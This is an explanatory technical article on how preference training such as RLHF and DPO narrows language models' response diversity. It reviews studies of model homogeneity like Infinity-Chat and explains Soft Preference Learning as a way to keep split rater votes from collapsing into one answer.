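# Training language models on competing preference signals, and its effect on the diversity of their responses

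## Background: preference training, conflicting signals and the spread of responses

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one response from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on example dialogues, and then on judgements about which of its responses are better. This last stage, preference training, makes models more useful but also tends to make their responses alike. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used one such model to generate a hundred very short stories about a doctor, and it repeatedly gave the doctor the same name.

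Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on one or a few responses where many good ones exist. This is not always bad. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. But mode collapse does harm in fiction, on contested questions, and in any system that generates many candidate solutions and keeps the best. Most preference training uses a single score for "better", although people often disagree about what is better. This raises the question of whether a model trained on several conflicting scores would keep more of the diversity in its responses.

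### How preference training works

The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three phases. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example responses, and the result serves as the reference model. The reference model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer in each pair. From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives any response y a single number r(y). The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

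exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Each response gets one score for all raters, so a 73 to 27 split produces the same lead of 1 whether the raters want different things or all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes.

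Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model under training, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, produces responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

(average of r(y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The factor β sets the weight of the KL penalty, and Slocum and colleagues put its usual values between 0.01 and 0.1. The penalty is useful because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, models often learn to produce nonsense that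 scores well.

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, so that the policy is simply a list of probabilities that add up to one. The appendix of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

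Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also worked out what happens without a penalty. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on those that tie for the top, and it does so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

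Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Turned round, the formula makes the reward equal to β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. The probability of each recorded choice then depends only on the policy and the reference model, and one can train the policy directly by minimising

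−log σ(β · log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β · log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

over the recorded pairs. Here y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Because DPO shares its target with RLHF, whatever the formula implies about the spread of responses applies, at least in theory, to both.

### Several signals and a running example

A preference signal is any source that scores or ranks responses: a group of raters, a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule, such as a test that code must pass. With several signals, each response has a list of scores, called its reward vector. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Signal 1 comes from readers who want a brief answer, and signal 2 comes from readers who want an exhaustive one.

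| Response | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Probability in the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B (exhaustive) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C (medium length) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The objective above requires one number per response. Converting a reward vector into one number is called scalarisation, and the most common method is a weighted sum. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and form the preference vector. For example, (0.5, 0.5) gives both signals equal weight, and (1, 0) gives signal 2 no weight.

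Some responses can be compared without weighting the signals. A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response scores higher on one signal without scoring lower on another, and the Pareto-optimal responses form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all on the front. A fourth response with scores (0.5, 0.5) would be off it, since C scores higher on both signals.

A Pareto-optimal response does not necessarily win under any weighted sum of the signals. With weight w on signal 1 and 1 − w on signal 2, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.6, so C wins only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If C had scored 0.45 on both signals, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but A or B would beat it under every weighting, because the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) calls responses that win under some range of weightings "supported".

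### What training on one signal does

If we train the policy on signal 1 alone, with β = 0.1, the rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for A, B and C become the factors exp(10) ≈ 22,026, exp(0) = 1 and exp(6) ≈ 403. The reference model assigns the three responses equal probability, so it cancels out. Dividing each factor by their total gives A a probability of 98.2%, B about 0.004% and C 1.8%.

C's reward was only 0.4 below A's, but A ends up far more likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Dividing the gap of 0.4 by β gives 4, so A is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as C. Similarly, a 73–27 split among raters becomes near-unanimity in the policy, an effect that Slocum and colleagues analysed. On this account, the concentration is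 the correct solution of the objective, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more exactly.

That seems to conflict with an older view of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say one of its purposes is to prevent mode collapse, and Korbak and colleagues say it preserves the original model's diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. In its account, the reward term creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it, so the outcome depends on β. In the example, the split between A, C and B would be 49%, 33% and 18% at β = 1. At β = 0.01, the low end of the usual range, A's share would be almost 100%.

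Experimental results are mixed. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity declined continuously without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but reduced training accuracy. But in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that a stronger penalty reduced both the quality and the diversity of a model's summaries. The formula describes a policy that has fitted its objective perfectly, and a real training run may stop well short of that. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of measured diversity, though it is a good guide to the direction in which training pulls the policy.

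The reference model also affects the spread of responses. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two responses earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. A good response that the reference model almost never produces therefore stays rare relative to an equally good one that it produces often.

Reference models have usually lost much of their diversity before preference training starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a checkpoint after every training stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. In the models trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed only 4 more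 points. In the ordinary chat models, fine-tuning removed 38%, DPO another 23 points and reinforcement learning another 5. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also found that models fine-tuned on more examples wrote stories about a narrower range of subjects. Competing preference signals can at best prevent the loss that comes after fine-tuning, unless developers find a way to use them to restore kinds of responses that the reference model has almost stopped producing.

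### Three kinds of spread and how to measure them

"Diversity" can mean three things in this field, and a method can improve any one of them without changing the others. Suppose a company trains one model on signal 1 and another on signal 2. One answers A 98.2% of the time, and the other answers B just as often. Each model gives nearly the same response every time, so the *spread within a prompt* is tiny. The *spread across settings*, meaning how much the responses differ when the preference vector or the choice of model changes, is large. If a rival company also trains a model on signal 1, it will answer like the first company's signal 1 model, so the *similarity between models* will be high. Researchers have found such similarity among deployed models on Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended prompts.

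| Measure | What it computes | Where it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the policy shares its probability among responses | Within a prompt | Whether differently worded responses mean the same |
| Self-BLEU | Overlap of words and phrases among responses to one prompt (lower means more varied) | Within a prompt | Meaning |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of the number lists with which a network represents each text's meaning | Within a prompt, or between models | Different methods in similar language |
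| pass@k, best@k | Chance that at least one of k samples is correct; score of the best of k samples | Within a prompt, indirectly | The difference between variety and reliability |
| Reward-space diversity | Average distance between the reward vectors of sampled responses | Within a prompt, or across settings | Wording, and anything that no signal scores |
| Hypervolume | Size of the region of reward space that a set of responses or models covers, measured from a fixed corner | Mostly across settings | How many distinct responses do the covering |

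*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines mode collapse as the fall in entropy that follows when training maximises only expected reward. In the example, training on signal 1 lowers the entropy from 1.10 to 0.09 (in natural logarithms), which is about the entropy of an even choice among 1.1 responses. Reward-space diversity, measured as the average absolute distance between the reward vectors of two independently drawn responses, falls from 0.89 to 0.04.

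On real text, diversity measures often disagree, especially when one measures wording and another measures meaning. Self-BLEU captures only surface overlap, so *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a measure that uses a language-model classifier to detect differences in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning models' lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their diversity of meaning, measured by embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the models were telling similar stories in varied words. Using 16 summaries for each of 500 texts, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF sharply reduced both lexical and embedding diversity within a prompt compared with fine-tuning alone, but a third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

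Even embeddings can miss important differences between responses. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether correct solutions to a mathematics problem used different approaches, such as algebra or geometry. They had a language model group the solutions by approach, and its groupings agreed with human labels 85% of the time. Standard diversity measures could distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

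The same experiments show why pass@k is a risky measure of variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes work that uses it, for k above 1, to show that post-training reduces diversity. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A variant with a bonus for textual variety had a slightly higher pass@32 but a lower expected number of approaches, 1.52.

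In the running example, too, the same narrow policy can do better or worse than the reference model, depending on which answer is correct. If B is correct, ten samples from the reference model include it 98.3% of the time, while ten from the policy trained on signal 1 include it about 0.04% of the time. If A is correct, the policy's first sample is right 98.2% of the time, compared with 33% for the reference model.

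Hypervolume needs similar care because it depends partly on where the researcher puts the corner from which it is measured. With the corner at (0, 0), C alone covers an area of 0.36, and including A and B adds nothing because each scores zero on one signal. A model that only ever answers C would therefore score as high as one that gives all three responses. With the corner at (−0.5, −0.5), C alone covers 1.21 and the three together cover 1.61.

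### Where the idea came from, and what to expect of it

Training on several objectives predates today's language models. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues connect their method to multi-objective reinforcement learning and to lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computation. Both keep solutions that are best under different subsets or weightings of the objectives, even when selecting by total score would discard them.

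In 2023, Casper and colleagues called for "multi-objective oversight" of language models, meaning feedback that rates outputs on several objectives. They did so partly because people's preferences differ. In the studies they surveyed, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, and a reward model that assumes a single underlying scale learns the majority's preferences and treats the minority's as noise. They also wanted a way to balance values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They discussed mode collapse separately, as a problem with the policy, but did note that an ensemble of reward functions can make a model's text more diverse.

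Conflicting preference signals might help keep a model's responses diverse. Training on a single overall score favours the few kinds of response that score well. When signals conflict, no response is best on all of them, so there is reason to keep several, such as one that ranks first on signal 1 and another that ranks first on signal 2. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues add that responses which excel on different signals differ in what they do, so trade-offs between signals guide variety in a useful direction, unlike random noise.

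The formula for the optimum gives reason to expect the opposite. It uses one number per response, however many signals are combined in it. Adding the two signals in the example gives A and B 1 each and C 1.2. The policy then leans towards C, a compromise response that neither signal ranks first. Without C, the signals would cancel out and A and B would tie. The policy would then keep both in the reference model's proportions, so the variety would come from the reference model rather than from the conflict.

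Preference signals with different names may hardly conflict. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied five objectives from an existing reward model to UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The five scores rose and fell almost together, so the reward vector was in effect a single number.

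## Infinity-Chat: how alike models' answers are, and how far raters disagree

Training on conflicting signals is worthwhile only if models' responses are too alike, and it can work only if people's preferences conflict on the requests that models receive. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on both points in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public log of conversations between users and chatbots. They then used a newer model, GPT-4o, to separate requests with a single right answer from those with many good ones, and to reword any unclear requests. This produced Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests. Examples include requests for a joke about electric vehicles and for a new smartwatch feature for senior citizens, and 58% of the set calls for creative writing of some kind.

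To check that the requests were open-ended, the researchers showed 100 of them to three people each. For 89 requests, a majority agreed that they were. In about a third of the individual answers, the rater estimated that a request had more than 20 reasonable responses.

### Repetition within a model and between models

Jiang and colleagues sent those 100 requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported on 25 of them in detail. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, with a cut-off (top-p 0.9) that excludes only the least likely words. They then measured how alike the responses were by embedding similarity, which has a maximum of 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

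Rewording a request made little difference to how similar the responses were. In a smaller test with 42 models, similarity averaged 0.82 among responses to one wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings of the same request.

Responses from different models were almost as similar. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The researchers also pooled all 1,250 responses to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average. In the running example, this corresponds to several companies' models all answering A.

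### Twenty-five raters for each response

For each of 50 requests, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5 and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of responses, for a total of 31,250 judgements. Preference datasets usually have about three raters per item, which is too few to distinguish a divided audience from one careless rater. With 25, it was clear that raters often disagreed about which response was better. On some pairs, their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other.

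The researchers then compared the average human rating with the scores of six reward models and of two language models acting as judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus. Across all 750 rated responses, the best-performing reward model, from the Tülu 3 project, had a correlation of 0.46 with the human average, but this fell to 0.20 on the 75 responses that divided raters most. GPT-4o's correlation, when it was asked for an overall quality score, fell from 0.43 to 0.38. The Tülu 3 model's correlation with raters' preferences between two responses was 0.40 over all 500 pairs and 0.21 over the 300 pairs that raters considered most similar in quality.

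Some of this drop would occur with any scorer. Responses that split the raters tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict, and an average of scattered votes is less certain. But GPT-4o's drop on the same 75 responses was much smaller, so these effects probably don't explain all of the reward model's decline. With so few responses, chance may account for part of the gap between the two.

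The more serious problem for training on competing signals is that averaging removes the conflict between readers before training begins. Suppose that half the readers in the running example want brief answers and half want exhaustive ones. A gets 1 from the first half and 0 from the second, so it averages 0.5, and so does B. A dull response that every reader scored at 0.5 would have the same average, so a reward model fitted to these averages could not distinguish it from A or B.

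Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models often give diverging scores to responses with similar average human ratings, which leads the trained model to overvalue one of them. If readers are evenly divided between A and B, but a fitting error makes the reward model score B at 0.6 instead of 0.5 while A stays at 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy makes B 2.7 times as likely as A at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, B is about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy almost never produces the response that half the readers prefer.

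Adding more reward models of this kind would not restore the conflict between preference signals, just as the five nearly parallel scores on UltraFeedback did not provide one. If developers fit each model to the average ratings of a similar crowd, the models all estimate the same quantity, and any differences between them may come from errors rather than from differences between readers.

A split vote also does not necessarily contain two usable signals. If the same people prefer brief answers on every prompt, a developer can fit one reward model to them and another to everyone else. But if people simply find different jokes funny, no grouping of raters will carry over to the next prompt. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by how evenly the votes on each item were spread, which is the same in both cases. Their data therefore show that raters disagree on open-ended requests, but not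 that the raters fall into stable groups.

### Re-examining the evidence for similarity

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* plots 25 models' responses to a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested this description on 750 new responses from 15 models and on 2,150 of the original responses, which Jiang's team had shared with them.

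Further analysis did not support the two clusters. When a language model noted what each response compared time to, 80.5% of the new responses used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with sculptors and pickpockets both more common than weavers. These shares overlap because some responses offered several metaphors. In the original data, rivers appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%. Part of the problem was the plot, which reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

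The corrected analysis shows that one metaphor dominates even more than the two-cluster description suggests, but also that the models produce many rarer ones without special prompting. The example also favoured the original argument, because of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was the one on which individual models repeated themselves most.

Their second objection is that the baseline compares responses to different requests. Such responses share no topic, so they naturally score near 0.1, and any two sensible answers to the same request will look close by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the idea in each response. Separately, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and took pairs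 from different clusters.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any two responses | not given | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues obtained the last row with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. With ordinary sampling, the share was at least as high. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it does, because pairs above 0.8 were still 1.9 to 3.1 times as common among the models' responses as among pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline also consists of model responses, so any habits of style that models share on a topic raise it too, and the comparison may understate how alike the models are.

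The count of eight models among the 50 closest responses has no proper baseline either, because nobody knows what the count would be for a group of varied writers. The count would be 1 if each model produced only its own kind of response, and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference.

Determining whether the models are unusually repetitive would require comparing their responses with people's responses to the same requests. Human writers have long compared time to a river, so a model that does it constantly may be copying its sources faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but did not use the results, because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

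They did reproduce one of the main findings, but they dispute what it means. Across their 15 models, several released after the first study, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was 0.805.

### Prompting as a cheap alternative

If rarer responses are already in a model's distribution, a different prompt may be enough to elicit them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, such as asking for one without clichés or telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. They compared each wording with the plain request on twelve topics, using three embedding-based measures of diversity, each applied within models, between models and over all responses. Each new wording produced more diverse responses in 80% to 92% of these comparisons. The poet prompt raised one measure of how many dimensions the pooled responses spread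 over from 13.8 to 44.8.

It is less clear whether the responses contained more ideas. A language model that labelled them found the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas per topic with the plain request and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that the labeller could classify to about 35%. But the share it could not classify roughly doubled, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the new responses.

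This still matters for training on competing signals because it sets a simple baseline to beat. A training method that modestly raises embedding diversity may achieve no more than one extra sentence in the prompt does. Jiang and colleagues want training to be part of the solution because it gives users variety by default. But a company can also do that by adding such a sentence to every request, without its users noticing.

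### Similar meaning in different form

Both of these studies rely heavily on embeddings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how much embeddings miss. They had people rate 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat responses for similarity of meaning and, separately, for similarity of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, while matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. The ratings for form depended mostly on things like lists, headers and length, and embedding similarity correlated with them at only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

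The team then compared 18 models on 279 Infinity-Chat requests, using 25 measures that range from word overlap to the way a response opens and closes. For each measure they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_intra is the average distance between two responses by the same model to one request, D_inter is the distance between responses by different models to one request, and D_random is the distance between responses drawn at random from all requests and models. N is 1 when different models are as close to each other as each is to itself, and 0 when they are as far apart as random responses.

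Similarity was highest when measured with embeddings, at 0.905. It was much lower when measured by word overlap, at 0.341 on BLEU, and lower still for how responses opened and closed, at 0.115 and 0.101. So the models gave broadly the same content in different words, and each had its own way of opening and closing a response.

The value of 0.905 needs the same caution as the original baseline. It is high partly because random responses are so far apart, at a distance of 0.895. Responses from two different models are still about 74% further apart than two responses from the same model (0.176 versus 0.101).

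Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive, with distances between a model's own responses falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Distances between different models' responses grew on 14 of 21 measures. These distances fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 10% when measured with sentence-by-sentence matching. A researcher who used only embeddings would conclude that the models are converging and miss the growing differences in detail. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trends don't point to any one cause.

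A user who asks one model the same question several times now gets less varied answers than before, although answers from different companies' models may differ more than they used to.

### The range of facts that models give

Variety also matters in factual answers, where a model may repeat the same few points about a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They split the responses into 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy as each resulting distribution.

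The range of claims has grown since late 2022 in every family of models except Qwen. But all 27 models gave a narrower range than the first 40 Google results for the same topic. Google averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, but the averages put it about 16% below Google. The true gap is probably larger, because the comparison adjusts for how completely each sample covers its source, and the search results covered theirs least completely.

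Larger models gave a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Giving a model web pages to draw on widened the range by an average of 657 on a base of 940, but topics connected with the United States gained more than those connected with many other countries. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims on topics tied to the country matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition. A model's claims can therefore become more diverse overall and still leave out what people in a given country write about their own history.

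The growing range of claims is compatible with the growing repetition that Qiu and colleagues observed. The 1.7 million responses work out to one per wording for each model, with and without web pages, so Wright and colleagues measured variety across 200 different requests about a topic. A model could vary its answers across those requests and still give nearly the same answer every time someone repeats one of them, which is the problem preference training is thought to cause.

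### Whether preference training is the cause

Almost all of this evidence comes from finished models, which differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning, preference data and size all at once. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity could come from shared pretraining data, alignment, memorisation, or training on text that other models wrote, but they do not claim to have found the cause. If two companies fine-tune on responses from the same third model, their models may resemble each other before either company collects any preference data.

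Qiu and colleagues compared checkpoints from two training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which gives more direct evidence of why models' answers are alike. The embedding distance between models from the two pipelines fell by about a third, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it only slightly, to 0.164. The models also became more similar by sentence matching and word overlap, but less similar in how they used headers, openings and closings.

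This is good evidence that models can converge in meaning during the preference stage. It fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that DPO further reduced the diversity of responses to the same prompt in ordinary chat models. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so they may have more in common than those of two rival companies. DPO also introduces new example responses along with the preferences, and the convergence could come from either. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the reference model and responses the same and change only the preference signal.

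## Soft Preference Learning: disagreeing raters pooled into one reward

The simplest way to train on conflicting preferences is to pool everyone's votes into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it. Slocum and colleagues worked out that when the vote is split, a policy trained this way at the usual settings almost always gives the majority's response. They proposed Soft Preference Learning (SPL), a change to the training objective that lets developers choose how closely the frequency of each response matches its share of the votes.

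### How a split vote becomes near-unanimity

Suppose a prompt has two responses, y and y′, and a share p of raters prefers y. A fitted Bradley–Terry reward model gives y the lead d = r(y) − r(y′) that maximises

p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The derivative of this expression is p − σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = p. The fitted model therefore predicts the vote share exactly, and the fitted lead is the log odds, d = log(p/(1 − p)).

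The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Dividing the result for y by the result for y′ gives

π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues write this as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. The result also applies to DPO.

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and 80% of raters prefer y, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the policy answers y 99.9999% of the time. If 70% prefer y, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and the policy answers y 99.98% of the time. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 100, and even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

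When raters disagree, the policy can keep giving both responses, but only if the vote is nearly even. For the minority's response to keep 10% of the probability, it needs at least 44.5% of the votes at β = 0.1 and 49.5% at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the policy would nearly always use one of two synonyms even if raters had no strong preference between them. This is true only if the votes lean one way, but they often will by chance. A hundred votes from completely indifferent raters split 55–45 or more unevenly over a third of the time, and at β = 0.1 a 55–45 split gives the word with more votes 88% of the probability.

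The formula extends to many responses, with p as the share of raters who rank a response first. In one of the paper's examples, 55% of people think raising the minimum wage is the best way to reduce inequality, while 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other policies. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β = 0.1, the trained model would recommend the minimum wage increase 99.996% of the time.

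### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

Soft Preference Learning starts from the fact that the KL divergence is a difference of two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, and it is large when the policy writes things that the reference model would rarely write. Subtracting the penalty therefore rewards variety and discourages unusual text, with the same weight β on both. SPL gives entropy a weight of its own, α, and maximises

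(average of r(y) over the policy's responses) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

The optimal policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). For a split vote, the right-hand side becomes π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), where p is the response's share of the vote. Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF. At α = 1 the exponent on p is 1, so if the reference model gives the responses equal probability, the policy gives each one a probability equal to its vote share.

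Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 would also remove the exponent on p, but it would tie the policy much more closely to the reference model. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y and the reference model favours y′ by nine to one. RLHF at β = 1 gives y a probability of 31%. SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it 76%, because it raises the reference model's odds to the power 0.1, which reduces them from nine to one to about 1.25 to one.

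The same shrinking also weakens the reference model's protection against bad text. If the reference model makes one response a million times less likely than another, raising its probabilities to the power 0.1 reduces that factor to about four. The reward model then has to keep out bad text almost by itself, although it is unreliable on unfamiliar text.

As with DPO, developers can skip the reward model and train directly on recorded pairs, by minimising

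−log σ(α · log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))).

Slocum and colleagues call the ratio α/β a global temperature, because the SPL optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the choice of each next word separately, so a long response has many chances to go wrong. Global temperature flattens the distribution over whole responses and keeps their order, so the likeliest response under DPO remains the likeliest. The formula gives these shares for the majority's response at β = 0.1, with an even reference model:

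| Global temperature α/β | α | 80–20 vote | 70–30 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.98% |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 99.9997% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 70% |

With more than two responses, proportional shares also require the votes to fit a single scale, which Slocum and colleagues state as an assumption. The running example violates this assumption if 70% of readers want brevity and rank the responses A, C, B, while 30% want detail and rank them B, C, A. Every pairwise vote then splits 70–30. On a single scale, A's lead over B would have to be the sum of A's lead over C and C's lead over B, so no set of scores reproduces all three votes. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B.

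At α = 1, these scores give A 53% of the responses, B 17%, and C 30%, even though no reader ranks C first. B's share is little more than half the share of readers who prefer it. With α = β = 0.1, A would get 99.7%. A higher α restores variety in both cases, but it cannot recover the two groups' separate preferences once the reward model has merged them.

### Whether the KL penalty causes the collapse

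The KL penalty, as Slocum and colleagues decompose it, includes an entropy term, which is the only part of the RLHF objective that directly rewards variety. Without the penalty, the diversity of responses would collapse completely. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of diversity, but it is more accurate to say that its weight, β, is too small for the entropy term to offset the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward.

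GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove a more general result about the same optimum. For any two responses and any reward,

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Replacing the difference in reward with the log-odds of a vote gives Slocum's formula, so the two teams agree on the optimum, but they disagree on the cause. GX-Chen's team attributes the concentration to the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. They note on their project page that regularising with entropy alone has the same problem.

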